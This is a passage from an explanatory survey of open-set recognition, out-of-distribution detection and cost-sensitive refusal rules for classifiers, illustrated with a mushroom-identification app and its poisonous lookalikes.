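$J_E$ is the entropic loss, $F(x)$ is the feature vector and $\xi$ is the minimum length wanted for known inputs. If $\xi$ is 50, a chanterelle with a vector of length 40 adds a penalty of 100 (before multiplying by $\lambda$), and so does an outsider with a vector of length 10. If the last layer adds no constants, a vector of length zero makes every raw score zero, so every class gets the same probability. A jack-o'-lantern's vector may therefore point in the same direction as a chanterelle's, as long as the jack-o'-lantern's is short.

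The table gives the share of known images that each method classified correctly when its threshold let through 1% of the test outsiders. The first three rows are for a network trained on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as training outsiders. The other rows are for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with training outsiders from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100, a similar collection of 100 other classes.

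| Test outsiders | Plain softmax | Extra class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Printed letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| The other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

The results are excellent on digits but much weaker on photographs. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than training without outsiders. The objectosphere loss needs two settings, $\lambda$ and $\xi$, which a developer can choose by holding back some of the training outsiders. This loss has had some success outside photography. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used it to identify 20 amino acids from their light-scattering spectra and reported inconclusive results for only 0.26% of known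 inputs, 89% fewer than with the entropic loss.

The choice of loss seems to matter less than the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that using an extra class worked less well than outlier exposure, but the two methods performed almost equally well when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them the same way. At thresholds that kept 95% of known images, both accepted an average of about 20% of images from outside the known classes across five settings, compared with 61% for a plain classifier. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

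### Why close examples teach more

Those averages hide a large difference between near and far outsiders. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a broad collection of everyday photographs, as training outsiders. These are the shares of test outsiders accepted at thresholds that kept 95% of known images:

| Known classes | Test outsiders | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
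| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76% | Under 1% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 48% | 10% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 76% | 47% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 85% | 85% |

CIFAR-10 includes trucks and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, so each collection contains lookalikes for classes in the other. Training on general photographs nearly eliminated errors on faces. It had little effect on errors on lookalikes when one collection supplied the known classes, and slightly increased them when the other did.

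The extra-class column uses the highest probability of any listed class, which combines both factors. Using only an estimate of $P(\text{known} \mid x)$, from a known-versus-outsider output trained alongside the classifier, led to 78% of the CIFAR-100 images being accepted, compared with 60% for the plain classifier. The network had probably learned what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 is more like CIFAR-10 in those respects. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score because the classifier's uncertainty still offers some protection when the training outsiders are unlike the real ones.

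Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with digits. Training on letters protected the digit classifier against CIFAR photographs, but training on CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. A network can reject a photograph of a truck by its colour or texture without learning anything about the shapes of digits. To reject a letter, it has to learn what makes a 5 different from an S, and it can use what it learned about shape to reject the truck as well.

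The loss function contributes to this effect. With an extra class, the loss on an outsider is $-\log p_{\text{other}}$, and its slope with respect to the "other" score is $p_{\text{other}} - 1$. Once the app gives a car 99.9% for "other", the slope is −0.001, and further cars barely change the network. A jack-o'-lantern given only 1% for "other" has a slope of −0.99, almost a thousand times as large. Training on such examples keeps changing the network until it picks up some feature, such as the gills, that distinguishes them from chanterelles.

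But it isn't enough for the outside examples to resemble the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outsiders and saw hardly any improvement. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outsiders for a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of outsider classes from ten to 30 improved detection, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, from 78.5% to 85.1%. Going to 50 added only 0.2 points. Giving the hardest outsiders more weight improved detection of the hardest test outsiders but made detection of noise slightly worse. A mushroom app would therefore need training images of many kinds of lookalike, along with some unrelated images, such as cars and puppies.

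### Finding and making lookalikes

For mushrooms, a developer could start with the species that poison centres and field guides already list as ones foragers confuse, and look for photographs of them. Where no such list exists, a developer could use related classes instead. Bisgin and colleagues used a hierarchy of categories to choose training outsiders for ImageNet, so a classifier of some hunting dogs was trained with other hunting dogs as outsiders. For chanterelles, though, this method would have missed the jack-o'-lantern, because it is not a close relative.

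Photographs of rare species may be scarce, and researchers have tried to make substitutes. The crudest method is to add noise to known images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. PROSER, a method that Bisgin and colleagues describe, mixes the intermediate features of two images from different known classes:

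$$\beta\, a + (1-\beta)\, b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two sets of features and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A mixture of chanterelle and puffball features lies between those two classes, and the network learns to reject inputs that fall there. A jack-o'-lantern's features may lie close to those of chanterelles, but on the side away from every other listed species, where no mixture would fall.

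Another option is to train a generator to look for the weak spots. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts: a generator that turns random numbers into artificial examples, and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, train a discriminator $D$ on known examples, real outsiders and generated ones together:

$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outsider}}[\log(1 - D(\bar{x}))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

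$D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is known, and $G(z)$ is what the generator makes from random input $z$. The first two terms train $D$ to accept known examples and reject real outsiders. The third trains $D$ to reject generated examples and $G$ to produce ones that $D$ accepts. As $D$ improves, $G$ has to produce harder examples. Both $D$ and $G$ work on the features of an existing classifier, which are much simpler to imitate than whole photographs.

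A perfect generator would produce examples identical to known ones, so $D$ would be learning to reject known classes such as chanterelles. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the last version of $D$ nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so they saved versions during training and chose the one that did best on a separate set of real outsiders. OpenGAN-0, their variant trained without real outsiders, still needs some to choose a version.

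In tests with Tiny ImageNet as the known classes, OpenGAN and OpenGAN-0 both averaged an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.918 for a discriminator trained on the same features with real outsiders alone. Most of the outsiders were far from the known classes, such as handwritten digits and street scenes. A harder test used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel. The outsiders there included strollers, which an ordinary network could call motorcycles. OpenGAN-0 scored 0.709 on this test, slightly below plain softmax at 0.721. Training on real outsiders alone gave 0.861, and adding generated ones raised this to 0.885. Generated outsiders worked better than real ones when the real ones came from about ten images, but real ones worked better when they came from about 50.

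Hendrycks and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about an earlier method that generates images near the classifier's boundary. The method raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, while training on real, varied outsiders raised it to 0.972. On present evidence, generated examples are useful alongside photographs of real outsiders but are a poor replacement for them.

### Learning only the outsiders it was shown

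The main worry about this approach is that the model will learn to recognise only the outsiders it was trained on. In an extreme example from Kong and Ramanan, a discriminator that worked directly on pixels, with CIFAR-10 photographs as its training outsiders, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 0.101 on handwritten digits. This means it ranked a digit as more familiar than an image from the known classes about 90% of the time. When the discriminator used the classifier's features instead of pixels, the AUROC on digits rose to 0.916, so much of the problem came from the choice of input.

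Bisgin and colleagues tested the worry at larger scale by keeping two groups of outsiders apart: classes that the network saw in training (through different photographs) and classes that were new to it. They compared plain training with the entropic loss, using both maximum softmax and maximum logit as scores. These are the AUROCs:

| Known classes | Test outsiders | Softmax, plain | Softmax, entropic | Logit, plain | Logit, entropic |
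|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Other four-legged animals, seen in training | 0.781 | 0.993 | 0.860 | 0.996 |
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles and food, new | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs, seen in training | 0.702 | 0.918 | 0.732 | 0.924 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals, new | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.829 |

The gains on outsider classes seen in training are very large, including for hunting dogs that closely resemble the known ones. The softmax score also improves on new classes, but switching to the maximum logit gives much of that gain without any training outsiders. In the last row, the plain network with the maximum logit beats the one trained on outsiders. The new classes here were also less like the known dogs than the training outsiders were, so they should have been easier to refuse. Adding PROSER's mixed features to the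 plain hunting-dog network did not solve the problem either, as the network then scored 0.798 on the new animals.

Supporters can reply that a safe app doesn't need to recognise every possible outsider. If a few dozen poisonous species account for most of the danger, a developer can train on those species, and the large gains in the first and third rows are the relevant ones. Bisgin and colleagues similarly advise developers to train on the outsiders they know are likely to appear, and to find some other solution when they don't know. This argument is weaker for an app sold in many countries, since lookalikes vary by region, or for a medical system that may encounter a new disease.

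### When detection cannot be learned

The alternative, training on known classes alone, has a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that if known inputs and outsiders may overlap, no method trained only on known examples can approach the best achievable error, as its training set grows, for every kind of outsider and every frequency at which outsiders appear.

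The best answer for an ambiguous photograph can depend on how common outsiders are, which photographs of chanterelles don't show. Suppose a certain view of an orange cap from above is equally common among chanterelles and outsiders. Accepting it is right 70% of the time if 30% of inputs are outsiders, but only 30% of the time if 70% are. A method trained only on chanterelles must give the same answer in both situations, so it will give the worse answer in one of them, however many photographs of chanterelles it has.

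Even without overlap, a method can't learn to detect outsiders in general from known examples alone. However many known photographs a developer collects, either unseen chanterelles or outsiders could fill the gaps between them. Fang and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for models of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends it to all models and to a weaker standard, under which a method only has to succeed eventually, with no limit set in advance on how many examples it needs.

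Garov and Chaudhuri also give sufficient conditions for the task to be possible. One is a fixed gap, a distance $\tau$ that always separates known inputs from outsiders. The classifier can then accept an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. No outsider can be that close, so there are no false acceptances, and fewer known inputs are rejected as the training examples fill in the known region. Without a fixed gap, the task is still possible if the two groups do not overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly.

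These conditions match the pattern in the experiments. Fang and colleagues define far outsiders by such a gap and show that a suitable model can learn to detect them. They say near outsiders may not be learnable, because some near tasks involve overlap, and they leave the theory of the near case open. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to commonly used measures and again find both impossible cases and practical ones in which the obstacles may not apply.

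These theorems assume that no outsiders appear in training, so they are, if anything, an argument for including some, though opponents of outsider training sometimes treat them as a reason to doubt any detector. A network trained with photographs of jack-o'-lanterns taken from above could learn that this view is common among poisonous mushrooms. It could then refuse to classify photographs taken from that angle, even though nothing in them separates jack-o'-lanterns from chanterelles. It would also refuse many real chanterelles photographed from above. The theorems still apply to lookalikes missing from the training set.

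### Learning outsiders from users' photographs

One way to get representative outsiders is to take them from the unlabelled photographs that users submit. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) presents a method of this kind called CoLOR. It starts with labelled photographs of known classes and a batch of unlabelled ones from actual use, which mix known classes with something new. The simplest approach would be to train a classifier to tell the two batches apart and treat whatever looks typical of the second as new, but this could mistake old, faded chanterelles for a new species if users photograph more of them than the developers did.

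CoLOR looks for a rule that marks many of the users' photographs as new while marking very few of the labelled ones. As long as the training set includes some faded chanterelles, a rule that marks them as new is penalized for it. The method comes with a guarantee, which assumes that some rule the model can represent separates the new class from the known ones without error, and that every kind of photograph users take of the known classes also occurs in the training set. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that weaker assumptions from earlier work are not enough, because under them any algorithm does no better than chance in some cases. In their experiments on images and product reviews, CoLOR outperformed existing methods when the mix of known examples changed, and it still performed well when the new class was a small part of the data.

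Dangerous lookalikes pose two problems for the method. It requires an error-free rule, and none can exist if a photo taken from above fits two species equally well. It also has to wait for users to photograph the new species, and meanwhile the app could tell them that their jack-o'-lantern mushrooms are chanterelles.

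## The case for letting error costs set the decision

The third group treats naming a mushroom as a decision under risk, since someone may eat it based on the answer. The app should estimate how likely each possibility is, then give the answer with the least expected harm.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard form of the rule. If $C(i,j)$ is the cost of answering $i$ when the truth is $j$, then

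$$\text{expected cost of answer } i = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, C(i,j)$$

Suppose an app only has to say whether a mushroom is edible, and its developer chooses these costs:

| Answer | Mushroom is edible | Mushroom is poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| "Edible" | 0 | 100 |
| "Poisonous" | 1 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, answering "edible" has an expected cost of $100p$ and answering "poisonous" has an expected cost of $1-p$. The app should say "edible" only if $100p < 1-p$, that is, if $p$ is below 1/101, or about 1%. A mushroom with a 3% chance of being poisonous is very probably edible, but the app should still call it poisonous. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Equal costs would give a threshold of 1/2. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 500 and 5 give the same threshold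 as 100 and 1.

Elkan also warns developers to measure every cost from the same starting point. A well-known lending dataset assigned a cost of 1 to turning away a customer who would have repaid and 0 to turning away one who would have defaulted, though the bank has the same amount of money in both cases. The mushroom table has the same flaw, because a forager who leaves a mushroom behind is equally well off whether or not it was edible. A consistent table would put 0 wherever the app says "poisonous" and −1 where it correctly says "edible", for the meal gained. The threshold stays at 1/101, but the totals change, which matters when adding up the harm an app does.

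### Adding the option to refuse

Suppose refusing to answer has a cost of $r$, which covers the trouble of finding an expert or going without the mushroom. The expected cost of answering "edible" must now also be lower than the cost of refusing, so $100p < r$, or $p < r/100$. Similarly, answering "poisonous" requires $1-p < r$.

| Cost of refusing | Say "edible" if $p$ is | Refuse if $p$ is | Say "poisonous" if $p$ is |
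|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 1 | Below 0.99% | Never | Above 0.99% |

Refusal is never the best choice in the last row because even at the worst point, where $p$ is 1/101, either answer has an expected cost of only 0.99.

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for refusing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes the version with costs, in which the classifier should refuse whenever the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of refusing, $r$. If every mistake costs 1, the expected cost of the best answer is 1 minus its probability, so the app refuses when its highest probability is below $1-r$. This is the confidence threshold that the first view recommends, and it is the best rule when all mistakes are equally harmful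 and the probabilities are right.

When some mistakes are much worse than others, minimizing expected cost and applying a confidence threshold can lead to very different decisions. Suppose that calling a mildly poisonous species edible costs 100 and calling a deadly one edible costs 100,000. If a photograph has a 0.3% chance of showing the mild species and a 0.001% chance of showing the deadly one, the expected cost of answering "edible" is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. An app with a refusal cost of 0.5 should therefore refuse, even though the mushroom is 99.7% likely to be edible, which would pass almost any confidence threshold.

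Medical systems can use the same rule to decide which patients need a human opinion. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives an example that assigns a cost of 1 to manual review, 5 to a false alarm and 20 to a missed case. The system clears patients whose risk is below 5%, flags those above 80% and sends the rest for review. The calculation assumes reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss some cases, the cost of review rises above 1 and the system should send fewer patients to review.

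Selective classification is a way to study refusal without deciding how bad a refusal is. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as a classifier combined with a second function that decides whether to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate if all mistakes count equally. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for answering changes. The mushroom app in the earlier table of test results named 900 of its 1,000 known mushrooms and got 40 of them wrong, so its coverage was 90% and its selective risk 4.4%. With the 200 outsiders included, it answered 936 of 1,200 photographs and got 76 wrong, so its coverage was 78% and its selective risk 8.1%. A published curve therefore means little unless the reader knows which outsiders, if any, it includes.

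### Changing the decision or changing the training

Many developers put the costs into training instead. They multiply the loss on each photograph of a poisonous specimen by 100, or sample those photographs 100 times as often, and then choose the class with the higher predicted probability.

Under ideal conditions this gives the same answers. Elkan proves that if the developer cuts the number of edible training photographs to a hundredth, a classifier with a threshold of 1/2 acts as if its threshold were 1/101, and weighting the poisonous ones by 100 has the same effect. The classifier would then estimate a 200/(200 + 98), or 67%, chance of being poisonous for a photograph whose true chance is 2%, and the app would call it poisonous.

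Real training often departs from this. Elkan gave reasons to expect rebalancing to have little effect on decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. For deep networks, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that importance weights changed the results early in training but mattered less as the network learned to separate the training classes. A network that fits every training photograph almost perfectly has almost no loss left to weight. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same decline on CIFAR-10 images. Both papers found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, restores some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that this is a strange way to control costs, since nobody knows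 how much regularization corresponds to a cost ratio of 100.

Weighting errors during training can also make a model worse. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays when a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. They trained one set of networks with the 99-to-1 weights. They trained the other with the ordinary loss and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second set did better on the weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training. Ordinary training also did better in their second application, image classification on CIFAR.

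Their explanation is that a loss function determines both which answer is best for a given probability and how much the network gains by telling cases apart. Weighting helps with the first but can weaken the second. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for a patient with a 50% chance it is 99%. The weighted loss therefore rewards the network less for learning what distinguishes these patients.

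Results from two applications may not hold for every model. A model too simple to represent the true probabilities may still benefit from weights, because they make it fit best near the decision threshold. But adjusting afterwards also spares the developer from retraining when the costs change, as Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*.

### When the probabilities are wrong

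The decision rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Suppose refusing to answer costs 0.5 and calling a poisonous specimen edible costs 100. If an app estimates a 0.4% chance that each specimen in a group of photographs is poisonous, it labels them all "edible", because the expected cost is only 0.4 each. If 3% are actually poisonous, the average cost is 3, six times the cost of refusing.

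Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, for decisions between two options, a developer can correct this kind of error by recalibrating, which replaces each reported probability with the share observed in test data, or by keeping the reported probabilities and moving the threshold. The two methods are equivalent as long as the observed share never falls when the reported probability rises. Both need a lot of data where the reported probabilities are low. Among 1,000 photographs with a true risk of 0.1%, we expect one poisonous mushroom, but finding none or two would not be surprising.

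Recalibration can't fix another error, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. Suppose the app reports a 0.4% risk for each of 1,000 photographs, and four of the mushrooms are in fact poisonous, so the app is perfectly calibrated. But all four are among the 100 photographs taken from above, so the risk is 4% in that group and zero in the other 900. The app labels all 1,000 mushrooms edible, and recalibration can't separate the two groups because both get the same score. Finding the difference takes further training or a method that checks calibration within many subgroups.

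Probabilities can also go out of date when a class becomes more or less common. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which amounts to multiplying the predicted odds of the class by the ratio of its new overall odds to its old ones. If 10% of the training mushrooms were poisonous but 30% of those that users photograph are, a reported 0.4% chance that a mushroom is poisonous should become 1.5%, and the app should refuse where it would have said "edible". *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines this correction and the error costs in a single threshold for medical classifiers. The formula assumes that poisonous mushrooms look the same as before, so it does not cover a poisonous species that was missing from the training set.

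Efforts to detect outsiders can make it harder to base decisions on error costs. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that training a model to be unsure about outsiders may worsen its calibration on the known classes. It proposes having the model also reject inputs for which the gap between confidence and accuracy is likely to be large.

### A poisonous species that is missing from the sum

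The more serious problem is that the expected cost includes harm from the listed classes only. Consider an app that lists the chanterelle, the king bolete and the death cap, which is included so that the app can warn people about it. A user photographs a jack-o'-lantern, and the raw scores are again 3, −2 and −3. Softmax gives the chanterelle 99.1% and the death cap 0.25%. The expected cost of "edible" is therefore about 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 for refusing, so the app labels the mushroom "edible". Jack-o'-lanterns are poisonous, but the calculation included only the chance that the mushroom was a death cap.

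Raising the penalty does not solve this. The app would refuse the photograph once the penalty for a poisoning exceeded about 204, but it would also refuse a real chanterelle with scores of 6, 1 and 0, because the probabilities are the same. If the network gave the jack-o'-lantern more confident scores of 12, 2 and 0, the penalty would have to exceed 81,000. In an app that lists only edible species, the calculated probability of poison is zero, so no finite penalty can change the answer.

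Weighting the known classes in training has the same limitation. Extra weight on death caps makes the network more cautious about photographs that look somewhat like death caps. The jack-o'-lantern looks like a chanterelle, so this caution barely extends to photographs of it.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a threshold on softmax confidence can fail completely when a class is missing. Suppose three known species always fit a photograph equally well, so softmax gives each of them one third. If one photograph has a 1% chance of showing a fourth, unlisted species and another has a 97% chance, softmax gives the same output for both, so any fixed threshold accepts both or refuses both. The example is artificial, but it shows that the failure doesn't depend on poor training, because the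 probabilities for the known species are exactly right. The paper notes that the maximum logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about unlisted classes.

### Putting outsiders into the cost table

The natural repair is to add a row for outsiders. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, set a cost for each wrong name given to a known input, a cost $r$ for refusing a known input, a cost for naming an outsider and a smaller one for refusing it. Let $c$ be the difference between the last two, and let $R(x)$ be the expected cost of the best name if the photograph does show a known class. The best rule follows in three steps:

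1. Among all inputs, photographs like $x$ that show known classes have density $(1-\pi)\,p(x \mid \text{known})$, where $\pi$ is the share of outsiders. Those that show outsiders have density $\pi\,p(x \mid \text{outsider})$.
2. Naming the photograph instead of refusing it changes the cost by $R(x) - r$ for each known input and by $c$ for each outsider.
3. The app should refuse if these changes, multiplied by the densities, add up to more than zero. Dividing by the density of known inputs gives the rule.

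$$\text{refuse if}\quad R(x) + c\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{outsider})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} > r$$

The first term is the cost that Chow's rule already counts. The second adds the harm from outsiders, using the density ratio from the argument for training on outsiders. For the jack-o'-lantern photograph, $R(x)$ is 0.25. With $c$ at 100 and $r$ at 0.5, the left side of the rule comes to:

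| Density of outsiders at $x$, compared with known inputs | 5% of inputs are outsiders | 30% of inputs are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.26, name it | 0.29, name it |
| One hundredth | 0.30, name it | 0.68, refuse |
| Equal | 5.5, refuse | 43, refuse |

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form. It reduces to Chow's rule when accepting an outsider carries no penalty, and to a threshold on the density ratio when misclassifying inputs from known classes carries none. When both kinds of mistake matter, neither a good confidence score nor a good outsider detector is enough on its own.

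The rule of Franc and colleagues assigns the same cost to naming an outsider, whatever name the app gives it. This suits a face-recognition system better than a mushroom app, where calling an unlisted poisonous species "chanterelle" may send someone to hospital but calling it "death cap" would not. A developer could give each name its own outsider cost. The second term would then affect which name is best as well as whether to refuse.

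The formula still needs the density ratio, which can't be worked out from the error costs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues to the combined rule, so known examples alone are not enough to learn it. Their method, POSCOD, learns the ratio from unlabelled photographs collected in use, as CoLOR does. It trains a classifier to tell these photographs from the known training images and corrects for those that show known classes.

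They tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, using the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and a set of plant photographs as outsiders. The table gives the risk averaged over thresholds. Risk is the mean of the error rate on accepted known images and the share of outsiders accepted, so lower is better.

| Score | Hard outsiders | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 17.5% | 9.4% |
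| Estimated density ratio alone | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| The two added, as the rule requires | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| The two combined by SIRC, an earlier method | 14.3% | 8.0% |

This is a large improvement, and it holds for outsiders that resemble the known classes. But half of each training mixture consisted of outsiders from the same collection as the test images, so the result shows how well the rule works when the developer has representative examples.

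Narasimhan and colleagues tested their method with and without training examples of the kind of outsiders it would face. They used CIFAR-100 as the known classes and measured the area under a risk–coverage curve that included outsiders, where lower is better. When the training mixture contained some of the same kind of outsiders as the test, the learned version of their method scored 0.199 on photographs of places, against 0.287 for softmax. When they trained it with random web images and tested it on house numbers, it scored 0.289. Another version, which used only known images and plugged an existing outsider score into the formula, did better on house numbers, at 0.204. But it was also unreliable, scoring worse than softmax on textures (0.461 against 0.350) and, in a separate test with ImageNet, on ImageNet-O, a collection of outsiders chosen because classifiers assign them to known classes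 with high confidence.

Later work still combines the two kinds of error. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) replaces the two terms with one ratio, which compares how common an input is among those the classifier gets right and among those it gets wrong. Assigning a known class to an outsider counts as an error, so the method doesn't require identifying why an answer was wrong. But the ratio doesn't distinguish fatal mistakes from harmless ones, so a mushroom app would still have to add the cost of each kind of mistake.

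In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) estimate separately, for each answer, the probabilities that the system has accepted an item from an unknown class, confused two known classes, or refused an item from a known class. Their method multiplies each probability by an adjustable weight and adds a penalty for refusals that may be due only to poor image quality. On image and audio benchmarks, it identified the system's mistakes at least as well as every method it was compared with. However, it assumes that unknown classes are spread evenly over the feature space. A jack-o'-lantern mushroom whose features fall among those of chanterelles would therefore get a low probability of being unknown, and even a large weight on accepting unknowns would add little to its estimated risk.

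A developer without photographs of the lookalikes can still put a cautious guess of their frequency into the formula. If one in 200 of the photographs that look like chanterelles shows a poisonous outsider, and that error costs 100, the outsiders alone bring the expected cost of "edible" to 0.5, and the app should refuse all such photographs. If the outsider is deadly and the error costs 100,000, one in 200,000 is enough to reach the same expected cost. Using these costs may therefore mean that the app never calls some species edible from a photograph.

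### When people disagree about the costs

One objection is that nobody knows the real costs of errors. Franc, Prusa and Paplham concede that these costs are hard to set because the harms, such as a night in hospital and a missed meal, come in different units. The costs also differ between users. A wrong name does very little harm to someone who photographs mushrooms for pleasure, but it could do a great deal of harm to a parent cooking for small children.

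Differences between users are the easier problem. Error costs are applied after training, so one set of probabilities can serve everyone, and the app can ask what the user intends to do and set its threshold accordingly. When costs remain uncertain, a range is often enough. Suppose two apps are tested on 1,000 edible and 100 poisonous mushrooms. The cautious one refuses 300 edible mushrooms and calls two poisonous ones edible, while the bolder one refuses 100 edible mushrooms and accepts ten poisonous ones. If a lost meal counts as 1 and a poisoning as $C$, the totals are $300 + 2C$ and $100 + 10C$, so the cautious app is better whenever $C$ is above 25. People who disagree about whether a poisoning is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a lost meal can still agree on the cautious app. Medical researchers make similar comparisons with net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms, weighted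 by a stated exchange rate, from the benefit of correct detections. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* covers this measure among others.

Another reply is to set limits on errors instead of assigning them costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham consider a system that must accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of outsiders, while making as few errors as possible. They prove that the best rule still adds the expected cost for known classes to a multiple of the density ratio; only the multiple and the threshold change. In an artificial example where they knew all the distributions, they required the system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outsiders. No threshold on confidence alone could meet both limits. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known inputs, and the best combination of the two reduced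 this to 13.3%.

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, set a separate error limit for each of two classes. A developer might require that the app call no more than 0.1% of poisonous mushrooms edible and no more than 5% of edible ones poisonous. The method learns one region of inputs that could be edible and another that could be poisonous, each large enough to meet its limit. It makes the overlap between them as small as possible and gives no answer for inputs that fall there. They prove that, with high probability, the true error rates will exceed the limits by at most a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples. Cutting the margin to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many photographs of poisonous mushrooms.

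The proof assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A limit of 0.1% for the listed poisonous species therefore does not cover a jack-o'-lantern that falls in the edible region. Kalan and colleagues also allow the method to assign all inputs that fall in neither region to one of the two classes. This is harmless under their assumptions, but a mushroom app could end up labeling an unfamiliar fungus edible, so a developer should make the app refuse those inputs.

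Conformal methods use held-out photographs of known species to set a refusal threshold with a formal guarantee on wrongful refusals, even if the classifier is badly calibrated. If only 30 of 999 held-out photographs look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, its conformal p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3.1%. An app that refuses whenever this value is 5% or less will wrongly refuse at most 5% of known inputs on average. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) notes that existing methods depend on joint exchangeability, which roughly means that the photographs' order carries no information, and proposes a way to relax this requirement.

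Like the simpler threshold, this guarantee doesn't limit how often the app accepts jack-o'-lanterns. To bound that rate, a tester would need many jack-o'-lantern photographs like the ones users will take. Even if the app refused every one of 300 such photographs, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 1%.

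## The case for leaving the final identification to people and tests

Many mycologists, toxicologists and doctors would not let software declare a mushroom safe, however high its score. They argue that because some species look the same in a photograph, an app may suggest names for someone to check, but a person who has examined the specimen should decide. In *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2024) argues that telling edible from toxic mushrooms takes real-world skills that current AI systems cannot reliably imitate.

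People who would leave the final identification to people and tests still disagree about whether residents should forage at all. When death caps appeared in residential parts of Ukiah, California, in November 2026, the state's poison control system told residents not to pick wild mushrooms, while a local mushroom club told them to learn the species first (Coryell, 2026, *Death caps in Mendocino County turn up in Ukiah neighborhoods, sightings show*).

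### What a photograph leaves out

A death cap has a sac around the base of its stem, often underground. A forager who cuts the stem leaves the sac behind, so a photograph of the picked mushroom may not show it. The paddy straw mushroom, a popular edible species in Asia, has a similar sac, but its spores are pink and the death cap's are white. To see the colour, a person makes a spore print by leaving the cap on paper for up to 24 hours. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) lists spore prints and a mycologist's examination among the things doctors need to identify what a patient ate.

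Smell and what the mushroom grows on can matter too. Gizmodo notes that foragers who find a mushroom on wood may have to identify the species of wood. The California Department of Public Health warned in its December 2025 advisory *Foraged Wild Mushrooms* that taste does not help identify death caps.

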